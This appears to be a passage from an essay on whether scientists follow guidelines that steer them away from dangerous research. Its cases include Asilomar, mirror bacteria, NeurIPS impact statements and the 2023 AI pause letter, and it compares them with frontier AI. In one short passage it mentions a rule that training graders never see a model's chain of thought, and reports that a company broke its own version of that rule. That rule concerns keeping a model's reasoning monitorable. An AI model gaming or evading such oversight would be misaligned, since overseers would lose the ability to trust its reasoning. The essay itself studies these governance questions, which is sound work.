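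The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment had about 50 professionals in each group, so the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 19 percentage points for a single decision. It would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. McNamara and colleagues also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no message about ethics, and their participants read the code once before making hypothetical decisions. Several earlier studies in other professions found fewer unethical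 decisions when people had a code, but others found no effect.

News stories may work better than codes. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the experiment, and none of them had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Nobody had assigned the story, so the students who remembered it may already have been more careful. Still, guideline writers risk little by describing an actual failure next to each recommendation.

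Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major sets of AI ethics guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in the field. He answered "No, most often not". He blamed the lack of enforcement, since someone who ignores a guideline risks little more than damage to their reputation or to their membership of a professional body. He also argued that companies publish guidelines partly to persuade legislators that no binding law is needed. His approach was mostly theoretical, and he relied on the experiment by McNamara and colleagues for evidence about individual decisions, so the two papers are not independent findings.

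The guidelines he reviewed also differed greatly from those that advocates of steering want. None discussed existential threats from AI, and most concentrated on qualities such as accountability, privacy and fairness. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, only one of which was addressed specifically to researchers. The most common principle, transparency, appeared in 73 of them. A team can claim to value transparency whatever it is building, but if a guideline names a line of research, outsiders can at least check who is still working on it. The record of AI ethics guidelines is therefore a reason to expect little of research guidelines, but it is not a direct test of them.

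### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have more power over researchers than the writers of an ethics code do, because careers depend on publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. The organisers told authors that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of this statement. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

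Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements. The statements varied widely in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. Common subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the year's papers and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance, and that the conference should be more open about how it handled the statements.

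In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors used it to indicate whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and to answer questions on topics such as experimental details and the limits of their results. They could answer no and explain why. Later conferences made the checklist compulsory and rejected papers before review if they lacked one.

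Researchers will evidently fill in a form when publication depends on it. Neither study tested whether anyone chose a different project as a result, which was unlikely because authors write the statement after doing the research. A conference could have more influence by announcing a year ahead that it would welcome papers on a safer method, or would not accept papers on a named dangerous one. Companies could still work on the dangerous method without publishing.

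### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The best-known case of scientists following their own advice began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes among people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

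Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed that joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria was fairly easy. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues, Boyer and Cohen among them, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

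- Giving bacteria genes for toxins or resistance to antibiotics that such bacteria did not already carry.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and it placed no limits on the rest of genetics. The delay it requested would last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines.

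About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for any harm, which helped to focus the discussion. By the end, the participants had replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits.

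The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Anyone who broke them could lose federal funding, on which most university biologists depended. The guidelines did not cover private companies, though many said they would follow them. Britain set up its own advisory group that year.

Berg, who had helped organise the moratorium, later maintained that everybody observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but no serious breach has come to light. Compliance with the guidelines was good but imperfect. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one.

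The rules also changed how people did research. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, where the experiment failed. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company that Boyer had co-founded, instead built the gene from synthetic DNA, which was much less restricted, and succeeded that year. This is probably the clearest example of a research guideline making a safer substitute more attractive, and it happened during a commercial race.

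Scientists had good reasons to comply, since they gave up only a few experiments, most of them only for months. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, after further research suggested the dangers were smaller than feared. If that research had confirmed the fears, scientists and companies would have had to give up far more. Asilomar therefore doesn't show that they would have accepted a lasting ban on valuable work.

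### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. It might grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

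In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* and published an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would take large investments. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without convincing new evidence of safety, and that funders refuse to support research with that goal. They said other work on mirror molecules could continue. Such molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

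Some of the people who gave the warning had something to lose by it. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell with public funding and gave up that goal after learning of the risks. In the terms of the previous section, she was like a company warning about its own product, which made the message harder to dismiss as an outsider's fear of science.

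After the report, scientists discussed mirror life at a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025 and held meetings on it at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. A new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, supported the discussions. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The committee can only advise governments, so its recommendation, like the original one, is not legally binding.

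Most of the argument since then has been about where research should stop. Almost nobody defends building a mirror bacterium, but many of the steps toward one involve useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who has made mirror versions of enzymes that copy genetic material, objects that restrictions could hold back valuable research on mirror molecules because of an organism that is still far off. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which would let scientists produce mirror proteins cheaply. It would greatly help in making drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

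The response shows impressive persuasion, but it is weak evidence so far that researchers are complying. If mirror bacteria were at least ten years away in 2024, their absence two years later doesn't show that anyone has held back. The real test will come when a laboratory can make most of the parts and a funder has to decide whether to pay for the next one. Adamala's decision is better evidence of compliance, because she stopped work she had already begun.

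### How AI compares

Both groups of biologists had advantages that guideline writers in AI lack:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few enough for leading scientists to meet in one place | A handful of laboratories with the relevant skills | A handful of companies for large training runs; many more for new methods |
| Commercial value | Small, but growing quickly from 1976 | Little for the bacteria, more for mirror molecules | Very high already |
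| Visibility of the work | Results usually published; no routine inspection | Results usually published; several difficult steps to observe | Much of it secret; large data centres easier to detect than ideas |
| Clarity of the line | Named kinds of DNA and experiment | Clear at the finished organism, disputed on the way | Clear for computing power, vague for autonomy or generality |

The number of actors is the least serious difference, because the managers of the leading AI companies could also meet in one room, and they control more of their field than any biologist did. A more serious difference is that AI companies compete for customers and investors, while biologists competed mainly for credit.

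Researchers can follow a guideline more easily before their work has commercial value. The limits on recombinant DNA came before the biotechnology industry, so following them did not require closing any factories. Genentech opened only a few months before the NIH published its guidelines. AI research that has not yet become a commercial product is therefore a better target for a guideline than programming agents that companies already sell. The timing of the two biological warnings also supports acting early. Berg's group published its warning within about a year of the key discovery, and the scientists who warned about mirror life wrote long before the key discovery in their field.

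Biologists also usually published their work, so colleagues would probably have noticed a forbidden experiment when its author tried to claim credit. That deterrent is weak inside an AI company that keeps its best methods secret. An employee could reveal a breach, but only if she knew about the guideline and was willing to risk her job.

Some recommendations in AI are as clear as those in biology were. A rule that graders should never see a model's chain of thought is about as precise as a rule against putting toxin genes into bacteria. OpenAI has at least reported breaking its own version of the chain-of-thought rule. Advice to build less general systems is less clear, and closer to the dispute over mirror ribosomes, where every useful step can also lead towards the danger.

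Halting AI work has been even harder than redirecting it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading company announced that it would comply. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The institute was asking companies to give up their main line of work, but no funder could enforce the request, and there was no agreed test for starting again.

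A pause can work on a smaller scale. In January 2012, after the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that might make the virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year while governments worked out safety rules. Like Berg's group, they paused a few named experiments and could continue related work.

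### What went with compliance

Researchers have complied most readily when a recommendation covered a narrow set of experiments, left them similar work to do and came from respected people in their own field. They also complied more readily when a funder could punish a breach and nobody was yet making much money from the work. These conditions tended to occur together, so we can't tell from these cases how much each one contributed. A powerful funder backed the stem-cell limits, but scientists hadn't agreed to them, and the best-funded researchers soon found ways to avoid them.

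Even near-unanimous agreement may not stop every researcher. An international summit in 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make babies until scientists had settled questions of safety and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Colleagues condemned him and a court sent him to prison, but only after the girls had been born. One such breach would be a minor failure for a guideline meant to reduce the number of researchers on a dangerous line of work, but a complete failure for a guideline on a technology like mirror bacteria, where a single release could be disastrous.

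The famous successes are also an unrepresentative sample of such recommendations. To take an invented example, suppose scientists publish 100 recommendations to avoid some line of research, and their colleagues follow 10. Historians write about 8 of the successes and 4 of the 90 failures. A reader who knew just those 12 cases would think that two-thirds of such recommendations work, when the true figure is one in ten. Nobody has the complete list needed to calculate the real rate. Most ignored recommendations probably appear only in papers that few people cited.

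Some recommendations may appear successful only because researchers would have avoided the work anyway, perhaps because it was too difficult, too expensive or of no interest to them. The stem-cell study is more informative here than the Asilomar story, because Furman and colleagues estimated what American scientists would have done without the limits.

To prepare for a similar study, guideline writers could choose two sets of early papers before they publish: one on each line of research they warn against, and one on a comparable line they don't mention. They could then count the researchers who build on each set over the next few years. This would work poorly for research that companies keep secret, unless the companies reported how many staff and how much computing power they assign to each line.
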